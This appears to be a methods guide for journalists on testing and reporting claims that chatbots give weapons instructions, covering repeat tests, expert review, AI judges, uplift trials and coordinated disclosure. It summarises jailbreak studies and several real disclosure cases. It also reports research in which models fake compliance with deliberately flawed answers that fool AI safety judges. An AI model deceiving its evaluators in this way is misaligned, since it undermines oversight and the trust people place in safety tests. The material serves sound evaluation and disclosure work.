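|---|---|
| 0%, because the transcript is a forgery | 100% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 50% | About 1 in a million |

The refusals practically rule out the claim that the chatbot usually answers, but they barely help to distinguish a forgery from a rare success. A reader who first thought these two equally likely should now put the chance of a forgery at 60%. To tell them apart with much more confidence, the reporter would need hundreds of attempts or a better record of the original conversation, such as the server log.

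If the chatbot's version has changed since the original test, refusals in a repeat test are evidence about the new version only. The old one may have answered every time. A reporter who gets twenty refusals can fairly write that the chatbot no longer gave the answer in twenty attempts, but not that the repeat test disproved the original claim. Similarly, a company's statement that it could not reproduce a result is informative only if the company also says which version it used, how many attempts it made and whether the filters were the same as on the day of the original test.

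A successful repeat is easier to interpret than a failed one, even on a newer version. It shows that the flaw exists now, whatever happened in the original session. It also makes the original transcript more believable, because the older version probably had the flaw too. But it doesn't show how often the flaw appears unless the reporter also counts the failed attempts.

### Models that stay the same

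With an open-weight model, a second tester can remove most of these uncertainties. They can download the same files, check that the files' digital fingerprints match, and use the same hidden instructions and temperature. If both testers also use Thinking Machines Lab's software, the same chips and the same program versions, they could in principle get the same answer word for word at temperature 0.

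Assessors need to run an open-weight model on their own machines, or on rented ones they control, because a company that hosts the model may serve a modified copy even though the published files stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies were hosting for customers.

A model's age does not prevent repeated testing. The experiment with 100 answers per request used a small version of Llama 2 three years after Tristan Harris made his claim about Llama 2 and anthrax.

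This makes 243 of 250 the easiest of NBC's figures to check, and it will stay that way as long as anyone keeps the files. It is also the least informative about ChatGPT, because it comes from models that people mostly download for research and software development. The rates for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini matter more to the public, but outsiders can check them only while OpenAI keeps those models available.

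Testing an archived version of the model can partly substitute for repeating the original session. OpenAI offers some models through its API under dated names, and Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the GPT-4o version of 6 August 2024 between June and December 2025. A repeat on a dated version is a fair test of the model, but it leaves out the app's filters, memory and routing. Sometimes the app itself provides access to an older version, as the Claude app did for The New York Times. Once a company retires a version, only the company can run it again.

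### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. These tests were far larger than any a newsroom could afford, and the companies described their methods in some detail. The tests also show how easily a result about a model can turn into a claim about a product.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which a version of Claude played the user and tried to draw four OpenAI models into harmful behaviour. The charted results come from about 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 messages each and another 250 of 80 messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as those for advice on attacking sporting events or instructions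 for improvised bombs. In most cases a simple, direct request was enough. o3 was much more cautious.

Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings will not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters. Anthropic used the API, and OpenAI had relaxed some of the filters that would normally have interfered with the tests. The simulated conversations also included custom hidden instructions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often permissive when these instructions encouraged cooperation. A developer using the API can write such instructions, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can't change the product's hidden instructions.

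A headline such as "ChatGPT gave bomb-making advice in safety tests" would mislead readers, though it would be easy to defend because OpenAI (2025), in its half of the exercise, describes the four models as the ones powering ChatGPT at the time. Readers would naturally conclude that someone had opened ChatGPT, asked about bombs and received instructions, which did not happen in these tests. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, avoids the problem by naming only the companies.

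It is unknown whether the public product's filters would have stopped nearly all of the dangerous answers or only some of them. Kirgis and colleagues found a gap between GPT-4o in the app and through the API, which gives some reason to expect a difference, though they didn't test weapons questions. To find out, someone would have had to send the same requests to ChatGPT, with all its filters on, and count the dangerous answers.

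Readers can't work out a compliance rate from Anthropic's published scores either. Claude Opus 4 rated how far each conversation went wrong, and the charts show the average rating for each model, so a score twice as high doesn't mean a model complied twice as often. The ratings also depend heavily on the 250 scenarios Anthropic chose as starting points. For that reason, according to the post, their absolute values mean nothing and only clear differences between models count.

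OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the API with some filters relaxed. One of its jailbreak tests used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, or roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The headline figure covers only the most harmful tenth of these attempts. If a model gave fully harmful answers in 5% of all attempts and harmless answers in the rest, half of its worst tenth would be failures, and it would score 50%. This measure is sensible for studying weak points, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of all jailbreak attempts that the model resisted.

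In another test, OpenAI checked whether models follow their hidden instructions when a user pushes against them. Its red-teamers had developed the conversations against particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them to the other models. OpenAI cautions that those other models may have weaknesses that the test misses. NBC's comparison may have the same limitation. A jailbreak that works on several OpenAI models but fails on Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok doesn't show that those four are safer in general, since a different jailbreak might produce the opposite result.

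In the test with 60 questions, the Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated judge, which often marked an answer as a failure when Claude had steered the user towards something harmless without bluntly refusing. OpenAI had little to gain from correcting the score in a competitor's favour, so the correction is fairly credible. Even with 1,200 attempts per model, the ranking depended on somebody reading the answers.

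## Checking whether the instructions are correct and would help anyone

Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of the answers that OpenAI's open-weight model oss-120b gave NBC News about creating biological weapons. The individual steps often looked correct, and some were technically advanced. But they seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

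This small review had one reader and covered ten answers out of hundreds, and NBC doesn't explain who picked the ten. It also provides little evidence about stronger models.

This kind of fault is hard to see in fluent text because nothing marks the place where something is missing. Suppose a model assembles a cake recipe from two cookbooks. The first uses self-raising flour, and the second uses plain flour and baking powder. If the model takes the flour from the second and everything else from the first, the recipe has no baking powder and the cake comes out flat, even though every line appears in a good cookbook.

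Readers without training can judge little more than the style of the instructions. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer in which the open-weight model QwQ-32B lists two dangerous-sounding chemicals that don't exist and describes how to make them.

Comparing an answer with published research catches false statements, but it is a poor way to find missing information. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) asked the chatbot site DeepAI about a virus and checked the replies against the literature. They were broadly consistent with what is publicly known about the virus's structure and replication, but they weren't a complete protocol. Alexe, a master's student in intelligence and security studies, also thinks the answers would be meaningful to somebody with the right training and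 a laboratory. That is harder to accept, since somebody with that training would probably know most of this already.

### A sound expert review

A stronger review would use several specialists and borrow some precautions from medical trials. Before anyone reads an answer, the specialists should agree on a rubric, a written list of what they will score. For weapons instructions, it should cover at least whether each step is correct, whether any step is missing, whether the steps fit together, and how much training a reader would need to notice and repair the faults. The reviewers also have to define "usable" before they start reading, because a frightening answer will influence the definition. One reviewer might take the word to mean that a graduate student could follow the text without correcting it, and another that the text would save an expert an afternoon in the library.

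Many rubrics in jailbreak research don't cover correctness. Nguyen and colleagues' stricter test uses a rubric from a set of tests called StrongREJECT. Judges using it must choose the higher score when they are unsure how convincing or specific an answer is. A detailed recipe for a chemical that doesn't exist could get full marks. The rubric is reasonable for finding weak safeguards, but a high score is not evidence that the instructions work.

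Reviewers should not know where a text came from, because expecting a chatbot to be dangerous or useless will affect how they judge it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) hid the source of samples from assessors in the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants submitted their samples under coded identities. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together, and the team wrote its analysis code before learning who had been in which group. A review of transcripts could copy most of this. A coordinator who doesn't rate anything would remove the model's name, the warnings and the chatty opening lines, and put every text into the same layout.

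The coordinator should then mix in passages from textbooks and answers that a specialist has deliberately spoiled. The textbook passages provide a comparison, since a chatbot answer that scores no higher than a library book probably adds little to it. The spoiled answers reveal how often reviewers miss a fault. Suppose a reviewer accepts 9 of 10 sound textbook passages as usable, but also 4 of 10 spoiled answers, and then accepts 24 of 40 chatbot answers, or 60%. If *s* is the share of chatbot answers that are really usable, then

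0.9*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.6, so *s* = 0.4

The best estimate is therefore 16 usable answers, not 24. This is rough because ten passages of each kind are too few to measure a reviewer's error rate precisely, but without the spoiled answers nobody would know that a correction was needed.

Finally, the reviewers should rate every text alone before they talk to each other, or the most senior person's opinion may become everybody's.

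### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers independently rate 40 answers as usable or unusable, with these results:

| | Reviewer B: usable | Reviewer B: unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: usable | 10 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: unusable | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 answers, or 75%. This sounds better than it is, because two people who rated at random would also agree fairly often. Each reviewer called 15 answers usable (37.5%) and 25 unusable (62.5%). If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would have agreed with probability

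0.375² + 0.625² ≈ 0.53

A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers' score of 0.47 means they share some idea of what "usable" means but often apply it differently. A newspaper could report that experts found 10 of the answers usable (both said so) or 20 (at least one did). It should give both figures and have a third specialist look at the ten disputed answers.

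*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports how often researchers agreed with an AI model that graded answers. They agreed 91% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe (kappa 0.82) and 79% of the time on whether a model had refused a harmless request (kappa 0.58). The researchers calculated both kappas by assuming 50% agreement by chance, and they deliberately picked examples that were hard to rate.

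Kappa matters most when nearly all the answers are bad. Suppose two reviewers agree that 36 of 40 answers are unusable. Of the remaining four, one reviewer calls two usable, and the other reviewer calls the other two usable. They agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero because they haven't agreed on a single usable answer. A company that reported only "90% agreement among experts" would hide their disagreement about which answers are usable.

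Reviewers can also agree closely and still be wrong. Two virologists who have never tried to grow a particular virus may both overlook the same missing step, and only the spoiled answers would reveal that.

### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

Many jailbreaks that appear to succeed produce answers of little use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) observed that most papers on new jailbreaks claimed high effectiveness, often with success rates near 100%, and found that the usual tests greatly overstated their effectiveness compared with human judgement. One reason was that jailbreaks that bypassed a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reported that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations.

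Measuring how much a jailbreak damages a model's answers about weapons is difficult, because the grader needs rare expertise and can't safely try the instructions out. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead used harmless questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked their answers. In one version, they reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs, which triggered a model's ordinary refusals without changing the correct answers.

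They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy counts only questions the model answered. If a model normally gets 80% right and gets 60% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even though several methods were about equally good at preventing refusals. So a jailbreak's success rate is a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

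The models in that study are now old, and newer ones lose much less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using multiple-choice science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost an average of 7.7%, and only about 2% under the strongest jailbreak. The researchers tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, so these figures apply more to skilled users than to casual ones.

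Anthropic employees found that jailbreaks mostly don't ruin the company's models' answers. The finding is fairly credible because Anthropic would benefit if the opposite were true. The employees recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to degrade answers when arguing that a model is safe. But choosing the right option from a list is easier than writing a long procedure whose steps must all fit together. Across all the models, performance fell more on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that needed the least (12.0%). In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

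Batalis's finding about oss-120b may therefore not apply to a leading model from 2026. We also don't know whether the jailbreak caused the faults she noticed or the model was incapable of better answers anyway. To find out, a reviewer would need answers to the same questions from a copy of the model that doesn't refuse and so needs no jailbreak.

A model may also write a bad answer on purpose. Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply with a deliberately flawed answer. Many models preferred pretending to refusing. Larger and newer models in Google's Gemini family pretended more often, while GPT-5 almost never did. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a detailed answer is the model's best attempt. The study doesn't show how often chatbots fake answers in ordinary use, because the researchers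 offered that option and illustrated it with examples.

### Why AI judges can't replace specialists

Tests with thousands of answers rely on AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. These judges are good at recognising plain refusals. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), every judge that worked from written instructions scored above 0.9 out of 1 at telling safe responses, such as refusals, from harmful ones. But they overrated answers that agreed to help without giving any, such as those that promised a step-by-step guide and then didn't provide it.

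AI judges do much worse on doubtful cases. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers from four open-weight models on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Outside raters, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, scored most of the answers. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used AI judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. One judge was right 45% of the time about one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time about another's.

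The test was harder than ordinary use because the researchers included only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which AI judges handle well. The result is still worrying, since most news reports are about the kind of answers that remained. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the people.

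A tester who knows a judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right, can correct for false alarms. If a judge labels 80% of attempts "harmful" but only 40% of those verdicts are right, the corrected rate is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. To measure the precision, the tester needs people to check a sample of the verdicts, and it may differ for another model or jailbreak.

Even if a judge always matched the human raters in this study, its verdicts wouldn't show whether instructions work, because the raters scored willingness to comply. An answer that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Panfilov and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by telling models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. These answers fooled every AI judge they tried, including two that are meant to separate compliance from accuracy. A simple detector that read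 the model's internal calculations did much better, but using one requires access to those calculations.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than at spotting bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Weapons instructions are explicitly about harm, but checking them takes specialist knowledge. An AI judge will therefore probably notice that an answer is about a poison, but is much less likely to notice that a step is wrong.

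### Trials with a control group

Correct instructions may still give no uplift, if people could have done just as well without them. To measure uplift, researchers give two groups of people the same task but give only one group a chatbot. They assign people to the groups at random so that the groups are otherwise alike.

In spring 2025 Anthropic commissioned a trial in which people without relevant scientific experience had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 members, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored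 much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. NBC News reported that neither group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties.

With so few people, one or two gifted planners could have changed the result. A plan that scores well on paper may also fail in practice. Anthropic's expert testers noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process with Opus 4, according to The Stack, but also found that the new models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

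In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on a wider range of problems. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The chatbots raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with chatbots beat experts who had only the internet.

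The paper describes the novices as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Raising accuracy from 5% to 17% multiplies the odds by about four and the accuracy by about 3.4. The effect is still large, and even the low end of the 95% range, 2.63, is well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. The chatbots often scored higher on their own than the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of them.

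Hong and colleagues' trial is the largest public test of whether such help improves people's work in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The participants had equipment and safety training but had to work out for themselves what to do. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic (the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series), Google (Gemini 2.5) and OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August. The filters that normally block dangerous biology were off.

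The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 points worse to 6 points better with chatbots. The team had expected success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

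The chatbot group did better on some smaller measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the gap could be due to chance. More of the chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a chatbot multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes a harmful effect, no effect and a substantial benefit. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%.

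The summaries "AI doesn't help novices make viruses" and "AI makes novices 40% more successful" are therefore both too strong. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

Anthropic has since tested newer models in a 2026 virology uplift trial, described in *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an "agentic" version of Mythos Preview, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. If a critical mistake is one that would make a plan fail, the average plan would still have failed, but its user would have had fewer mistakes to fix.

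| Trial | What people did | Models | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Wrote a plan in up to two days | Claude 4 models | Lower scores | Much higher scores, fewer critical mistakes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems at a computer | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 5% correct | Just over 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | Mid-2025 models from three companies | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
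| Anthropic, 2026 | Virology uplift trial | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Score of 0.27 | Score of up to 0.68 |

The nature of the work is a better explanation than the age of the models for why Zhang's novices gained so much and Hong's so little, since both teams used models from mid-2025. In reflections published by METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors recalls that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Those questions came from experts who knew what to ask, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice by hand.

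### "It is already on the internet"

Some scientists agree with the companies' usual reply that the information is already public. Batalis told NBC News that scientific papers include detailed materials and methods so that others can repeat the work, and that anyone who searches Google can find what the chatbot found. On this view, amateurs fail because they lack laboratory skills, which no text can supply.

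The laboratory trial supports the point about skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a technique is easier to learn by watching it. The models often gave people the wrong genetic sequences and materials. People with chatbots asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Past ricin cases support this. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mostly because the people involved made crude preparations of very low purity. Most of these people had no chatbot, but published information about ricin was available throughout the period. She also cites an assessment that the doctor in the Gujarat case, who had consulted a chatbot, had not managed to isolate any ricin when police stopped him.

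Others reply that a chatbot does more than repeat what is public. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told NBC News that carrying out an attack remains a major challenge, but that an expert who answers every question "with infinite patience" is more useful than no expert. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can also tailor a published paper to the reader's level and equipment.

The trials are good evidence on this point because everyone in the control groups had the internet. If people with a chatbot do better, online access to the information can't explain the difference. Anthropic says it chose the internet as the comparison for its planning trials because that is the most easily accessible alternative. In those trials and in Zhang and colleagues' study, chatbots clearly improved planning and problem-solving on paper. Donoughe co-wrote that study, so it isn't independent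 support for his opinion, but its data are much stronger evidence than a quotation.

In a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper, and the chatbots' advantage disappeared. People with chatbots scored 0.534 and people without them 0.582, a difference too small to mean much. The team suspects that the paper already gave participants the most useful help a chatbot could have offered. This evidence is tentative because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions. But if this explanation is right, both sides have a point, because the information was public and the chatbot still helped people who would not have found it.

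Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because what the tests can show is limited. But it also concludes that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards, since the risk was plausible. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder, but the models they used are now more than a year old.

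The claim that chatbots mainly help trained people has the least direct evidence, although several specialists find it the most worrying. It is plausible, because a trained biologist could recognise many of the wrong sequences that the models gave Hong's novices. Jens Kuhn's point about the difficulty of turning a virus into a weapon also suggests that planning help could matter more to trained people than laboratory advice. But the trials by Hong and Zhang and Anthropic's 2025 trial enrolled only novices. To test the claim, researchers would have to give trained biologists a harmless task outside their specialty, with and without a chatbot, and compare how far they got.

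## Reporting a failure to developers, coordinators and governments

Someone with good evidence that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions has to decide whom to tell, and in what order. Software security has a practice for this called coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed time. Longpre and colleagues trace the practice back three decades and cite research showing that it greatly speeds up companies' fixes. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software makers.

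Suppose a researcher discovers that a photo app lets strangers open private albums. She privately sends the company the steps to reproduce the problem. Its engineers follow them, find a missing check in the code, and agree with her on a publication date, often 45 or 90 days away. After the company releases a corrected version, she publishes her findings with a CVE number, a shared public identifier for the flaw. If the company ignores her, or if other apps use the same code, she can ask a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, to contact everyone affected.

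### Where chatbots don't fit the procedure

A chatbot may refuse a request 98 times and answer it twice, whereas the check in the photo app is either present or missing. Longpre and colleagues point out that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A company that cuts the compliance rate from 40% to 2% has made real progress, but a persistent user can still get an answer. Calling the failure "fixed" therefore means little until the company and the finder agree on a target rate and on how many test attempts would show that it has been met.

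Companies also can't usually fix these flaws by correcting one faulty line of code. They can train the model to refuse the reported prompt, or filter out text that resembles it, but a reworded prompt may still work. The flaws are harder to count than ordinary software bugs, because two jailbreaks that differ by a sentence could be one flaw or two. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with small variations could flood a reporting system. A flaw may also come back when the company retrains the model or loosens a filter for an unrelated reason.

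Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so reporting one only to OpenAI doesn't warn Google or Anthropic. Nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Once most users have updated the photo app, publishing the details of its flaw does little harm. Instructions for making a poison, however, remain dangerous after the chatbot stops giving them. An agreed publication date can therefore determine when the finder may disclose that the safeguards failed, but publishing the chatbot's answer would still be unsafe after that date.

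### Twelve systems for reporting flaws

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the most prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people who worked for AI developers. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Those who did often had to work out which of several forms applied to their case.

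The table shows seven of the 12 systems. Bugcrowd and HackerOne are companies that handle reports for developers, and MITRE is a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems.

| Reporting system | Fields in the form | Required fields | Kinds of information collected | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 7 | 4 | 11 | No |
| OpenAI, Report Content | 12–15 | 6–9 | 8 | No |
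| Google, AI bug bounty | 10–12 | 8–9 | 12 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 9–20 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 | 13 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | 7 | 9 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 53 | 15 | 19 | No |

The researchers found that only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, while 8 share or coordinate reports with other organisations and 9 offer a route to publication. A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information, since OpenAI's seven-field form covers more than its longer one.

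Most forms lack separate fields for the version and access route, and only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the reporter has gone public or is about to. Developers and coordinators use the answer to decide which reports are urgent. For example, a company that knows a newspaper will publish on Friday can deal with that report first.

The comparison covers forms and stated policies. It doesn't measure how often companies reply to reports or fix the flaws, and a company with a poor form could still have an excellent team reading the reports.

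### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues' proposed remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to several organisations. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the person answers "yes" to the last question, the form stops the report and directs them to specialised authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the case counts as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A tester who obtained weapons instructions without harming anyone would answer "no" and then "yes", which presumably makes the case a vulnerability.

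The reporter then gives details of the system, what happened, who could be harmed, how to reproduce the flaw and any plans to publish. The form has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because some problems look minor in one conversation but serious across millions. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough report can have up to 30. In the last of the eight steps, the reporter can download the report and keep it, or choose recipients from a list that the software suggests. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report itself.

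Suppose a tester finds that a jailbreak for Marlow, the fictional chatbot from earlier, also works on two competing chatbots. Today she might fill in a form for each of the three developers, one for CERT/CC and one for an incident database. With FLARE-AI she would name the three models once and select all five recipients. Because the report has a standard structure that computers can read, each recipient's software could pass it to the right team without anyone retyping it.

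Each extra recipient of a report is another place from which dangerous text could leak. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give full technical details to developers but only public information to incident databases. Child-safety experts suggested a similar division for their field, with the evidence going to the authorities and a cleaned-up report to everyone else. This division would also suit weapons instructions. But FLARE-AI's opening check covers only child abuse material, so a tester with a weapons transcript should decide what each recipient needs before attaching anything.

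There is little evidence yet on how well the form works. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and the designers then clarified confusing terms and added an "unknown" option. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Several recipients have agreed to connect to it, but receiving a report doesn't oblige a company to act on it.

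### What happened to some real reports

In 2024 a hacker and artist who calls himself Amadon got ChatGPT to explain how to make explosives. *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb* (Paganini, 2024) reports that an explosives expert consulted by TechCrunch thought the instructions could enable someone to make a bomb. Amadon reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. He learned that the programme did not cover model safety, and Bugcrowd pointed him to another channel. GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* notes that OpenAI did not comment on the press report.

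The exclusion predated Amadon's report. TechTarget quoted it when the bounty began in 2023, including the explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". That describes jailbreaks fairly well, but it is a poor reason to make someone start the reporting process again when an expert thinks the chatbot's answer could help build a bomb.

David Kuszmar found a way around GPT-4o's safeguards in November 2024. SC Media reports that he turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December, according to its public note on the flaw (Cullen, 2025), and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

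This is close to how software disclosure is supposed to work, with a private report, a coordinator, a delay and a public record. The coordinator also got a reply that Kuszmar had been unable to get on his own. But the record has little detail about the outcome. The note says OpenAI had "mitigated" the flaw, while in its quoted statement the company only thanks the finder and says it is constantly working to make its models safer. Neither gives a compliance rate before or after the change.

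A second CERT/CC case shows how software terms can mislead when they describe a chatbot. In March 2025 the centre contacted several developers about jailbreaks found by Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle. The Chinese developer DeepSeek replied three weeks later that some supposedly leaked internal details were hallucinations, and that it considered the case a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural flaw. Cullen records DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected". In a note about ordinary software, that would mean the product doesn't have the flaw, but DeepSeek was disputing what kind of flaw it was and promised to keep improving its protections.

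NBC News sent OpenAI the results of its jailbreak tests after the company asked for vulnerability submissions in August 2025. OpenAI replied that requests for help with mass harm break its rules, that it constantly refines its models and that it regularly hosts vulnerability challenges. It didn't explain why the jailbreak still seemed to work on several models in October. OpenAI may have judged the flaw too minor to fix, tried to fix it and failed, or not finished fixing it.

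The slowest publicly visible response was to a report about graphic images. In May 2026 researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, alerted OpenAI to a prompt that made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures. They received an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. OpenAI announced more safeguards after the BBC contacted it in June, but Mindgard found that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images. We can't infer from this how OpenAI handles reports about pathogens, which may go to a different team.

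These cases became public partly because something went wrong, and flaws fixed quickly after a private report rarely make the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often developers ignore reports. They do show that an acknowledgement is weak evidence of a fix. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that organisations should track the issues that testers find, rank them by risk, and verify that a fix doesn't introduce new problems. A useful reply to the person who reported the flaw would include the report's status in that process and the versions the company retested.

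### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety flaws, but its public programme still excludes jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for reports of AI agents taking harmful actions, leaks of confidential company information and ways of evading account bans. Hidden text that hijacks a user's agent qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold would be far too high for weapons instructions, but it shows that a bounty can set a minimum success rate for a flaw that appears only sometimes.

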